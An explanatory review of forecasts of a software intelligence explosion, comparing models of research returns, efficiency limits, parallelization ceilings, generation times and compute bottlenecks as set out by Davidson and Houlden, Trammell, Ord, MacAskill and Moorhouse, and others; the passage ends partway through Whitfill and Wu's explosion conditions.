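Even a short period of acceleration would matter, so the defenders' case does not depend on such extreme speeds. In Eth and Davidson's example, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a month. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days, so all five raise efficiency 32-fold in under 11 weeks. That gain would remain even if r then dropped below 1. If r is instead 0.7 from the start, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and the same 32-fold gain takes about ten months. Eth and Davidson consider even this slower path roughly comparable to the current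 yearly gain from software and hardware combined, at a time when AI could already do all AI research.

No one in this group expects r to stay above 1 forever. Eth and Davidson note that it must reach zero at the fundamental limits of software, where no amount of effort brings further progress. Chan and colleagues also accept that r must eventually fall below 1, and say it is uncertain how much progress is possible first. Their calculation requires r to hold steady through about nine doublings, with efficiency growing more than sixfold a year at the start and doubling every two weeks by the end. They concede that researchers have mainly tested the formula on much slower growth, of a few percent a year.

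## The case that returns fall as software nears its limits

Even Eth and Davidson accept that r must reach zero at the efficiency limit, where further research can't make software more efficient. Forecasters therefore need to know how much improvement remains before that limit, and whether r falls all the way there or only near the end.

### What sets the limit

Any ability requires some minimum amount of computation. Davidson and Houlden point out that no software could make a basic calculator think like a top human expert. Learning also has a minimum, since a system must process enough data to tell good answers from bad ones. The physical limits on computing apply mostly to hardware. Landauer's principle, for example, gives the least energy needed to erase one bit, but not the number of operations a task takes, which is what better software reduces. No known theorem gives a useful minimum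 for anything as broad as AI research, so Davidson and Houlden start from the human brain.

They estimate that a human uses about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to learn over a lifetime. In what they call a toy calculation, they assume that training the first AI able to do all AI research takes 10²⁸ operations, or 10,000 times as many. Allowing for uncertainty in both numbers, they put the gap at two to six orders of magnitude.

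The brain is not at the limit either. Davidson and Houlden list seven ways to improve on human learning and guess how much each could multiply its efficiency:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| Much more training data | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More of the data relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
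| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the low guesses gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives about 14. Davidson and Houlden consider 14 extreme and suspect some double counting, so they lower it to 10. Adding the gap between AI and the brain gives 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

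The first row is the most uncertain. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ synapses but takes in only about 10⁹ data points in 30 years, at one per second. Language models learn most efficiently with about 20 data points per adjustable parameter, which for a brain would mean 2 × 10¹⁵ data points. If brains followed the same rule, a smaller network trained for longer could match a brain with about 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation. But Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that brains may well follow a different rule.

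The range describes how much more AI could learn from a fixed amount of compute, not how far the compute needed for a fixed ability could fall. Cutting 10²⁸ operations by sixteen orders of magnitude would leave 10¹², about a second's work for a phone, and nobody expects that to be enough to train an AI to the level of an expert researcher. So at the high end of the range, most of the room for improvement consists of abilities far above the human level, which no one has observed.

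Past gains are also much smaller. The training needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, which is 2.8 orders of magnitude and less than half of even the low estimate. Davidson and Houlden accept this as a reason for skepticism and call the distance to the limit a massive remaining uncertainty.

### A straight-line decline

The simplest way to build a limit into the formula is to let r fall by the same amount with each tenfold gain in efficiency. If r starts at r₀ and the limit is D orders of magnitude away, then after x orders of magnitude

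r = r₀(1 − x/D)

This falls to 1, where a fully automated loop stops accelerating, at

x = D(1 − 1/r₀)

Davidson and Houlden use this rule both to adjust r before full automation and to simulate what happens afterward. With D = 10 and r₀ = 1.7, r falls by 0.17 per order of magnitude and reaches 1 after 4.1 orders of magnitude. If r₀ is 1.2, r reaches 1 after only 1.7 orders of magnitude, a gain of less than 50-fold.

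The rule also gives the total gain from a permanent thousandfold increase in research input. Since r is the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of input, adding up the gains as r falls gives D(1 − e^(−3r₀/D)) orders of magnitude. The table assumes that r and D use the same measure of efficiency.

| Distance to the limit, D | Orders of magnitude until r = 1 (r₀ = 1.2) | Orders of magnitude until r = 1 (r₀ = 1.7) | Gain from 1,000 times the input (r₀ = 1.2) | Gain from 1,000 times the input (r₀ = 1.7) |
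|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 500-fold | 2,700-fold |
| 10 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 1,100-fold | 9,900-fold |
| 16 | 2.7 | 6.6 | 1,700-fold | 23,000-fold |
| No limit | never | never | 4,000-fold | 126,000-fold |

Even with the nearest limit, a thousandfold increase in input still improves efficiency 500-fold or more. The decline in returns weakens forecasts of sustained acceleration much more, because these depend on r staying above 1 and the central estimates start only slightly above it. Raising r₀ from 1.2 to 1.7 delays the point where r falls below 1 almost as much as moving the limit from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. Davidson and Houlden get from 1.7 to 1.2 with a single adjustment, which allows for progress up to 2030.

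That step appears to be slightly too large. They expect three orders of magnitude of progress by 2030 and subtract 0.17 for each, which assumes the limit is about 10 orders of magnitude away today. But their central estimate is that the limit will be 11 orders of magnitude away at full automation, which would make it 14 today. Dividing 1.7 by 14 gives a loss of 0.12 per order of magnitude, so r would be about 1.3 when full automation arrives. Under the straight-line rule, r would then fall to 1 after 2.8 more orders of magnitude instead of 1.8.

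Chan and colleagues forecast that progress would become ten times faster in 17 months, but with this decline it never reaches that pace when D is 10 or 16. If λ stays at their 1.40, r starts at their 1.39, and β rises as r falls, the pace peaks at about four times its starting level with D = 10 and about nine times with D = 16.

### Returns that hold until the end

A straight line is a convenient choice, and Davidson and Houlden say it could easily be very wrong in either direction. Returns might fall while software is still far from the limit, perhaps because many of the remaining gains require huge experiments that no one has the compute to run. Or they might stay near their current value until software is within a factor of ten of the limit.

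The choice between these shapes can matter more than the distance to the limit. With the same exponents and D = 10, returns that stay flat until the last order of magnitude let the loop accelerate through nine orders of magnitude, or about 30 doublings. Under the formula, progress is then more than 3,000 times as fast as at the start, compared with a peak of four times under a straight-line decline. The larger number is not credible, since research would run into other obstacles long before then. Both calculations use the same measured r and the same limit, so the whole difference comes from the assumed shape of the decline.

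As software improves, r could hold steady until the limits are close, or it could fall much earlier. A distant limit may not affect today's research, because the problems researchers are working on might be no harder than usual until few remain. But people tend to find large, general improvements first. If the remaining improvements are smaller as well as harder, r falls long before they run out.

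Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* makes a forecast that depends heavily on this choice. Its median forecast is about six orders of magnitude of software progress in the first year, measured in effective compute (the extra scale that would bring the same improvement without any new ideas). If only six orders of magnitude remained, that year's progress would use them all. If 11 remained and r fell in a straight line from 1.2, r would be below 0.6 by the end of the year. Progress on that scale would then have to come mostly from a very large initial speed-up rather than from a loop that keeps accelerating.

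### Davidson and Houlden's simulations

Davidson and Houlden combine the limit with their other guesses in a simulation. The simulation begins when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This increases research labor 900-fold, close to a thousandfold, while compute stays fixed.

Davidson and Houlden compare several estimates of the immediate effect on software progress. In one survey, five AI researchers' answers imply that progress would be about 10 times as fast when they were asked for a total, and 28 times as fast when they were asked about each source of speed-up separately. A calculation based on how much researchers thought losing compute would slow them down gives 21. The formula gives 15, because having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the speed of progress by 2.8, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies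 it by a further 5.5. Davidson and Houlden choose a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because earlier AI systems will already have made some of the easy discoveries.

From there, r falls in a straight line. The simulations draw its starting value from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and the distance to the limit from 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace. One such year is worth about one order of magnitude of effective compute. The results are:

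| Total AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round the one-year figures to 60% and 20%. Three years of progress is substantial, about the difference between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT.

The one-year figures are surprisingly uninformative about r or the limit. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to compute, so three years of total progress from software alone means six years of software progress. If the initial speed-up lasted a year, with no feedback and no limit, it would have to be at least sixfold, which has a 60% chance under their assumptions. Ten years of total progress would take a twentyfold speed-up, which has a 17% chance. These probabilities almost exactly match the simulated results, so runs that accelerate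 and runs that slow down must roughly cancel out at those thresholds.

Feedback makes rapid progress over four months more likely. At a constant pace, there would be a 21% chance of making three years' progress in that time and no chance of making ten years' progress. In the simulations, those chances are 41% and 12%, so a substantial minority of runs accelerate sharply before falling returns slow them down. On the median settings, though, the pace rises by at most about a third after the initial jump and then declines.

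Two variations give similar results. In one, developers use part of each software gain to shorten training runs, which barely changes the results. In the other, AI speeds up research gradually over the five years before full automation. That version starts earlier, when r is higher and the limit is further away, and it raises the chance of ten years' progress within one year to 32%.

Davidson and Houlden also conclude that AI progress won't be 30 times faster over a whole year without a major change in how AI works. They guess that at most 16 years of progress remain before software reaches its limit, so no simulation can produce 30 years of progress.

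### Are returns already falling?

Some skeptics argue that research already has steeply diminishing returns, however far software is from its limits. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. If the loop's strength is the same thing as r, then r is roughly 0.1 to 0.2. Nearly all published estimates are far higher. The exception is Tadepalli's 0.10, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale of training.

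In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence* (2026), Naam, a futurist and novelist, argues that returns diminish at every step from AI activity to better AI. Naam cites OpenAI, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. If experiments rise as a power of tokens, the exponent is about 0.1. Naam calls the resulting estimate of the feedback loop's strength tentative and asks for better data.

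But token counts don't measure research labor, and experiment counts don't measure software efficiency. If agents use many tokens on work that a person used to do quickly, token use will rise much faster than research input. If the company's chips are already busy, more labor can't produce many more experiments, though it may produce better ones. The figure is good evidence that token counts exaggerate research input, but it doesn't show that r is falling, let alone that software is close to a limit.

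Rising costs don't show that r is falling either. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports a finding by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that AI progress has sped up while each unit of it has become more expensive. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In Jones's law, this means β is above zero, which the forecasters of an explosion also assume. Even if r stays at 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.8 times as much cumulative research as the one before. To show that r is falling, the skeptics would need to find that this multiple is growing.

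Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen used the term "complexity brake" for the idea that progress in understanding intelligence makes further progress harder. *Lossy self-improvement* combines this idea with the claim that adding compute and agents brings more loss and repetition. The formula already covers both effects, the brake through β and the repetition through a λ below 1. They could be strong enough to keep r below 1, but only measurement can show whether they are.

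Another objection concerns the axes on which people measure progress. A fixed test leaves less room for improvement as scores rise, and designers choose its difficulty so that models don't reach the top too soon. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* therefore argues that test results would look much the same however fast AI was improving. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a score. The scores form a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute, but the curve flattens when they are plotted against compute itself, because each additional 10 points takes ten times as much compute as the previous 10.

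The objection applies to Naam's conclusion to the extent that it rests on scores or other measures with no fixed relation to research ability. If every 10 points made AI researchers ten times as productive, the flattening curve would be compatible with an r of 1 or more, but if the gain were only 20%, Naam would be right that the loop is much too weak. The result can therefore depend on the choice of axes, but correcting them doesn't by itself produce a high r. Those who expect an explosion also need a conversion from ability to research productivity, and Davidson and Houlden's is a rough guess.

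Naam also sees no sign of acceleration so far, but newer evidence counts against that. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic had made as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier pace. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted the most useful evidence. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show whether r is rising or falling, because progress can speed up while r falls if research input grows fast enough.

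### Signs of an approaching limit

The most direct sign of falling returns would be that research has to grow by a larger factor for each doubling of efficiency. If r fell from 1.2 to 0.6, that factor would rise from 1.8 to 3.2. Researchers could track it if companies published consistent figures for labor, experiments and efficiency.

At the recent pace of progress, a gradual decline in r would take years to detect. Suppose r falls in a straight line from 1.2 to zero at a limit 10 orders of magnitude away. It then drops by 0.12 for each order of magnitude of progress. Davidson and Houlden cite a rate of one order of magnitude every two years for training algorithms, which would lower r by 0.3 in five years. The published intervals for r are several times wider than that. If returns instead stay flat until the last order of magnitude, r would show no decline until software had covered about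 90% of the distance to the limit, counted in orders of magnitude.

Slower progress on one old task would be weaker evidence, because that task may already need close to the minimum possible compute while harder tasks still have plenty of room to improve. In image recognition, OpenAI found that the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, whereas Epoch AI's broader estimate was nine months. Davidson and Houlden attribute the difference to easy discoveries that become available only with larger hardware. A limit on AI software as a whole should slow progress at every level of ability, including the newest.

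If progress stalled while AI still needed thousands of times more computation than a person to learn the same skills, software would probably not have reached its efficiency limit, since the brain shows that more efficient learning is possible. The more likely causes would be a shortage of ideas or compute, or hardware constraints.

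## The case that research can absorb only so much effort at once

Returns could also fail at very high effort while software is still far from its limits. Jones's law puts no cap on how much research effort is useful at one time. Even with λ below 1, every doubling of the workforce speeds up progress by the same factor, whether it grows from 100 to 200 or from 100 million to 200 million.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers it implausible that returns would hold if research effort grew this much. Trammell, who heads economics at Epoch AI, contrasts making goods with making discoveries. A company that doubles its workers, buildings and materials can make at least twice as many goods by doing everything twice. Two research teams that do the same work make the same discovery twice, and the second copy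 is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks, have people do them at the same time and combine the results.

Trammell gives the example of a factory whose engineers want to make robots faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double its productivity within ten minutes. They have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, and they will probably need several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but without one, adding staff cannot remove the wait. The limit isn't permanent. With better tools, including better robots, engineers might be able to rebuild the same factory much faster.

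### Why AI experiments cannot all run at once

AI researchers can run many experiments side by side because the experiments are computations, but they still have to choose what to try, and they choose better once they have seen earlier results. There are far too many possible models to try them all and keep the best, though a lab could do so in principle with enough chips. Trammell points out that a model with 10 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings even if each parameter is a single bit. Storing them all with present technology would take a structure so large that light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

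Individual experiments also take time, because many of their computations can't start until earlier ones finish. In a training run, each adjustment to the model starts from the result of the previous one. More chips allow more runs at once, but shortening a single run takes a technical advance, such as faster chips, and with hardware fixed, that advance would have to come from software.

The researchers also need to coordinate. A million automated researchers are useful only if they can avoid duplicating work, spread out across promising directions, learn from one another's results and combine their findings.

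### A ceiling on useful effort

In Trammell's model, effective research input is whichever is scarcer, the raw input or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide, coordinate and recombine the work. Trammell's article describes the model in words. In the notation of Jones's law, with P for the parallelization ceiling (the most research input that a field can use productively at one time with its current tools and organization), it becomes

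dA/dt = δ min(R, P)^λ A^(1−β)

As long as R is below P, this is exactly Jones's law. Above P, more researchers add nothing until the ceiling rises.

Suppose research input jumps a thousandfold but the ceiling stays at ten times the original input. With λ = 0.8, progress speeds up about 6-fold, compared with 250-fold without the ceiling. With r = 1.2, efficiency rises 16-fold before growth returns to its old rate, compared with 4,000-fold without the ceiling.

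But the ceiling would rise as technology improved, so a forecast for the feedback loop depends on how fast it rises. Let m be the number of times the ceiling doubles for each doubling of software efficiency. Automated research input rises in proportion to efficiency, as before. Once the ceiling holds research back, the growth rate of A is proportional to

A^(λm − β)

so growth accelerates only if m is greater than β/λ, which is 1/r. Trammell distinguishes three cases, and the table gives the matching values of m. The last column uses the halved version of Chan and colleagues' exponents (λ = 0.70, β = 0.505 and r = 1.39).

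| Result | How fast the ceiling rises | Value of m | Pace after a thousandfold gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion as usual | At least as fast as research input | 1 or more | 3.8 times the starting pace |
| Slower explosion | Slower than research input, but faster than the technological frontier | Between 1/r and 1 | 2.4 times, if m = 0.9 |
| No lasting acceleration | Just fast enough for ordinary exponential growth | 1/r, here 0.72 | Unchanged |

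Trammell's condition for a slower explosion fits the equation if one measures the technological frontier by the research input that steady progress requires. That input doubles 1/r times for each doubling of efficiency. When m equals 1/r, automation can still raise the growth rate once, by increasing research effort from the old workforce's level to the ceiling, but growth then stays at the higher rate. If m is below 1/r, growth slows.

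If r is 3, an explosion needs the ceiling to double only once for every three doublings of efficiency. But most central estimates of r are not far above 1. At 1.2, m has to exceed 0.83, and at Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 it has to exceed 0.93, so the ceiling would have to rise almost as fast as the workforce. Trammell says researchers have barely studied how fast the ceiling rises.

### How a ceiling could stay hidden

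Past data could fit Jones's law perfectly even if a ceiling exists. While R is below P, the value of P has no effect on progress, so no method of estimating λ and β can detect it. The data would be the same whether the ceiling were at twice the current research input or a million times it.

Trammell thinks this is roughly what happened, because tools for dividing up research have usually improved fast enough that the shortage of researchers mattered more. There is also an economic reason to expect it. Researchers are expensive, so an employer with no useful work left for them has little reason to hire more. Research input would therefore tend to stay below the ceiling even if the ceiling were fairly close. Automated researchers would cost much less, which would weaken that restraint just as their numbers jumped.

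The historical estimates of r are still useful, because a feedback loop on fixed hardware fizzles in Trammell's model if r is below 1, just as it does in the standard model. When r is above 1, whether the loop accelerates depends on m, so a measured r of 1.4 removes one obstacle to an explosion without showing that one would follow.

Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, and objects mainly to the evidence usually given for one and to forecasts of when it would happen.

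### Returns that fade gradually

The constraint would probably tighten gradually rather than impose a sharp ceiling, because some research tasks are much easier to divide than others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes this milder version and credits it to Trammell. A growing population of AI researchers takes on the most divisible tasks first. Each further group finds tasks that are harder to divide, until almost nothing remains except waiting for experiments that must run in sequence.

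They represent this with a logarithm in place of the power R^λ:

growth rate of A = θ log R

where θ is a constant. Every tenfold increase in research input now adds the same amount to the growth rate, whereas under Jones's law it multiplies the growth rate by the same factor. MacAskill and Moorhouse choose the units of R so that a 1% increase in today's research input raises growth by 0.75%, as it would with λ = 0.75. For small changes in effort, the two formulas are therefore almost indistinguishable.

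MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example for technology in the whole economy, where they take current progress to be 1.5% a year. Under the logarithmic formula, ten million times the research input raises this to 19.6% a year, about 13 times the current rate. Under Jones's law with λ = 0.75, the same input would at first make progress almost 180,000 times as fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether AI could bring a century of progress in a decade, which requires a tenfold speed-up. A thirteenfold speed-up is enough, but the logarithmic formula leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and they accept that their case is no longer clear once that is included.

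The same formula gives a speed-up of about six for a thousandfold increase in research effort. The speed-up has no ceiling, but the effective λ (the percentage by which growth rises for each 1% of extra research) falls from 0.75 to about 0.12.

The logarithm has an even greater effect on the feedback loop. If β is 0.5 and λ starts at 0.75, r starts at 1.5, which would normally be high enough for sustained acceleration. But growth accelerates only while the effective λ is above β, and under the logarithmic formula the effective λ falls to 0.5 by the time research input has doubled. Growth peaks there, only about 7% above its starting rate.

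This shows that two formulas can give the same effect for a few more researchers today but opposite answers about whether automation sets off an explosion. The logarithmic formula may still be wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse chose it to illustrate a possibility, and they matched it to an assumed value of λ.

### Acceleration without a singularity

If ideas do not get harder to find (β = 0), the logarithmic formula gives a different result. Let research input rise in proportion to efficiency, choose units so that R = A, and set θ to 1. The formula becomes

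dA/dt = A log A

Ord uses this equation to show that growth can keep accelerating without ever reaching infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. The argument applies to any formula in which the speed of progress depends only on the current level, dA/dt = f(A). A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the total time needed to go from a starting level A₀ to infinity is

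t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If this integral is finite, A reaches infinity at time t*. If the integral is infinite, A can pass any level given enough time but is finite at every moment.

When f(A) is a power of A, the integral is finite for every exponent above 1, so in the usual model any loop that accelerates also ends in a singularity. For A log A, the integral is log(log A), which rises extremely slowly but has no upper bound, so A would take forever to reach infinity. Its growth rate still keeps rising. Solving the equation gives A = A₀^(eᵗ), so the logarithm of A grows exponentially. If efficiency goes from 10 to 100 in one period, it reaches 10,000 in the next and 100 million in the one after that.

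Ord thinks A log A could describe a research community in which each researcher contributes slightly more as the population grows, for example because researchers learn from one another. But the range of formulas between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow, and Ord accepts that duplicated work or harder problems could easily move growth outside it. Growth within this range is much more likely because each round of improvement takes time.

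### The time between generations

The formulas so far treat feedback as continuous, with each improvement immediately making the researchers better at finding the next one. In practice, someone has to develop an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time.

If the generation time is fixed, a singularity is impossible. Only a finite number of generations can pass before any date, and each brings a finite gain, so the total is finite no matter how quickly the gains grow. The same is true if generations get shorter but always take at least some minimum time, such as a day.

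A singularity therefore requires generation times to shrink toward zero fast enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Ord takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher who imagined in 1985 that automated researchers would take over speeding up computers. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on, for a total of four years. But if generations last 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on, their sum grows without limit, so there is no singularity even though generation times still shrink toward zero.

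Doubling times can hide this constraint. If each generation brings more doublings than the last, the average doubling time shrinks toward zero even if the generation time stays the same. By the end of the forecast by Chan and colleagues, efficiency doubles every two weeks. If building a successor took three months, each generation would have to deliver about six doublings, a 64-fold gain, before its improvements fed back into the research.

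If their calculation keeps λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and the same starting pace, but research input grows only once every three months, when a new system is ready, efficiency takes 27 months to rise 370-fold instead of 17. After 19 months, when efficiency becomes infinite in the original calculation, it has risen about 25-fold in this one. After three years it has risen almost 300,000-fold, and growth is still accelerating. Even with exponents this favorable to an explosion, a three-month delay removes the singularity and postpones the fastest progress by many months, but it does not make later progress slow.

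The change probably overstates the delay for some improvements, since a company can start using a cheaper way of running its models immediately, without training a new model. In Ord's examples, feedback loops in AI development range from seconds (redesigning the software around a model) to months (improving pretraining, the first and longest stage of training) to decades (developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technique). The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes.

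Ord considers it quite plausible that growth will go through four phases. It would start at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain, then accelerate as automation shortens the generations. When the generations can't get any shorter, growth would settle at a much faster exponential rate, then level off as software approaches its limits. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year, which Ord considers fast enough to be dangerous.

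We can't determine from measurements in advance whether growth would end in a singularity, because the integral depends on f(A) all the way to infinity. For example, if the monthly growth rate started at 10% and rose by 10 percentage points every month, growth would accelerate forever without a singularity. A measured r above 1 is evidence for a powerful loop, but Ord considers it limited evidence and suggests that AI companies also report their generation times.

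### How automation could raise the ceiling

Automated research could make these constraints less severe. Copies of an AI system can start with the same training and project information, and they can share code and experiment records without the years of education and settling in that people need. Trammell accepts that switching from human to automated researchers could therefore raise the ceiling a great deal at once. If the ceiling rose more than a thousandfold, a thousandfold increase in research input would not reach it. But this jump would happen only once, and a workforce that kept growing could still reach the ceiling later.

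Copies of one model also tend to think alike, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Trammell expects later AI teams to be more varied than human ones, because developers can alter neural networks much more easily than human brains, but current AI teams are much less varied.

Better AI researchers would also reduce the number of researchers needed. An AI system with better judgment about which experiments to run needs fewer experiments, and one that thinks faster shortens the parts of research that consist of thinking. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, much of the 900-fold increase in research labor comes from faster thinking, so only a 30-fold increase in the number of researchers has to stay within the limit on how many can usefully work at once. The experiments don't get any faster, however, and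 they would take up a growing share of the total time.

MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a chess game as evidence that ability can outweigh numbers. In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, beat a public team in which four world-class players suggested moves and tens of thousands of people analyzed them and voted. The example also supports Trammell, because voting is a crude way of combining analysis, and a team with better tools for pooling its work might have done better.

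MacAskill and Moorhouse cite research by Ekerdt and Wu (2024) suggesting that about half of the apparent loss from adding researchers comes from hiring less able people as the profession expands, rather than from duplicated work. Copies of an AI system don't get less able as their number grows, so λ might be closer to 1 for them than for people. That would speed up progress below the ceiling without raising the ceiling.

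Developers can also shorten each generation. Chan and colleagues mention repeatedly improving one model after its main training, instead of starting again each time, and using gains in training efficiency to reach the same ability with a shorter run. They say it is unclear how far either approach can go. A company that uses an efficiency gain to finish training sooner also cannot use the same gain to train a more capable model.

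Researchers could still help when there are too many of them for all to run experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human labor to designing the most informative experiments and analyzing the results in detail. Existing data and simulations could replace some new experiments. Labs could also try several approaches at once instead of waiting to see whether the first one works, as the Manhattan Project did with methods of enriching uranium. These measures shorten the sequence of necessary steps, but each probably helps less once researchers have made the obvious improvements.

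Finally, researchers can work on the coordination tools. Trammell's example is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents so that one project can use more compute productively. If automated researchers improve such tools as quickly as they improve AI software, m could be 1 or more and the usual forecast would hold. But improving these tools is also research, so it too can absorb only so much effort at once.

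Trammell proposes measuring the ceiling by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and comparing their progress. Researchers could see at what group size extra agents mostly repeat one another's work or get in one another's way, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools. The groups would need the same starting point and deadline, because otherwise researchers couldn't separate the limits of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem.

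## The case that compute and unautomated tasks hold progress back

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, however well they coordinate. Over the years used to estimate r, the compute available for experiments grew along with the number of researchers. A software intelligence explosion would run on a fixed stock of chips, so each extra researcher might achieve less than the estimates suggest. The explosion could also stall on parts of the research that AI still can't do.

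### What rising compute contributed

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill use OpenAI figures in which compute accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in research input. The estimate of r = 1.29 counts only staff as input, so it attributes to staff all the progress that the extra compute made possible.

To estimate what labor can do without more compute, Ho and Whitfill combine the two inputs in a formula that economists call Cobb–Douglas:

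F = K^γ R^(1−γ)

Here K is compute for experiments, R is research labor, γ is the weight on compute, and F takes the place of R in Jones's law. With K fixed, doubling labor multiplies F by only 2^(1−γ), so the returns r fall from λ/β to (1−γ)λ/β. If γ is two-thirds, r falls to a third of its measured value. The estimate for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63, and the one based on OpenAI's staff and budget from 0.96 to 0.32. All of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are then below 1, although the top of the language-model interval is 1.07.

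The weight of two-thirds is compute's share of research spending. Using that share as the weight assumes that companies divide their money so that the last dollar spent on chips brings as much progress as the last dollar spent on staff. The assumption fails for companies that can't hire as fast as they would like.

Davidson makes a much smaller reduction for the growth in compute, from about 4 to 3. On this view, the most important experiments use about as much compute as training a leading model. Leading models grew along with the supply of compute, so companies could not run more of these experiments, and progress in those years did not depend on running more. Whether the right reduction is a quarter or two-thirds therefore depends on which experiments matter most.

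### How fixed compute can cap progress

Cobb–Douglas is one case of a more general formula, in which the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labor can replace compute:

F = [γK^ρ + (1−γ)R^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

If σ is above 1, ρ is positive and F can grow without limit as labor grows, even on fixed chips. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so R^ρ shrinks toward zero as R rises and only the compute term remains. Measured in units where K, R and F all equal 1 today, F can then never exceed

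γ^(1/ρ) = (1/γ)^(σ/(1−σ))

With σ = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, the cap is 2. Similarly, a project that spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for chips would still take half as long as before if the thinking took no time.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calculates the cap for a range of elasticities, giving compute and labor equal weight. The last column below adds the speed-up from a thousandfold increase in labor, calculated with the same formula. Both columns use λ = 1 and ignore the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

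| σ | Highest possible speed-up | Speed-up from 1,000 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 0.71 | 6 | 4.9 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 10 |
| 0.87 | 102 | 13 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 | 18 |
| 1 | no cap | 32 |

When σ is near 1, a small change in σ changes the cap a lot but changes the effect of a thousandfold increase much less. Both also depend on the weights. Raising γ from a half to two-thirds lowers the cap at σ = 0.83 from 32 to less than 8.

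Economists' estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labor and physical capital in other industries range from about 0.45 to 0.87, according to Davidson. Researchers at Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for US manufacturing and argued that, at that value, a software explosion would end before efficiency had risen tenfold. Davidson considers such figures weak evidence about AI research. They often come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, so applying them to a thousandfold change means extrapolating far beyond the data. They measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. Most also cover only effects within about a year, and longer studies tend to find higher elasticities. Jones has suggested that this is because companies eventually redesign production around whichever input is plentiful. Fast automated researchers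 might reorganize their work in weeks, but they would still have to find a way to do it with fewer experiments.

### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from the choices of AI companies themselves. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. A company that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will use more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. The size of that response gives σ:

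log(K/R) = σ log(wage/price of compute) + constant

With K as total research compute, σ comes out at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Labor could then readily replace compute.

Their other specification counts experiments at the scale of the company's leading models, by dividing research compute by training compute. This gives σ = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible under the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

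The results differ because computation became much cheaper relative to wages, while frontier experiments became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computation as its price fell, which is what one would expect if they could use it in place of labor. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages. Spending a growing share on something as its price rises suggests that companies could not replace it with labor.

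For a fully automated loop on fixed chips, Whitfill and Wu derive a different explosion condition for each range of σ. In Jones's notation, they are:

- **σ above 1:** λ > β, the usual condition that r exceeds 1.
- **σ equal to 1:** (1−γ)λ > β, the Cobb–Douglas condition.
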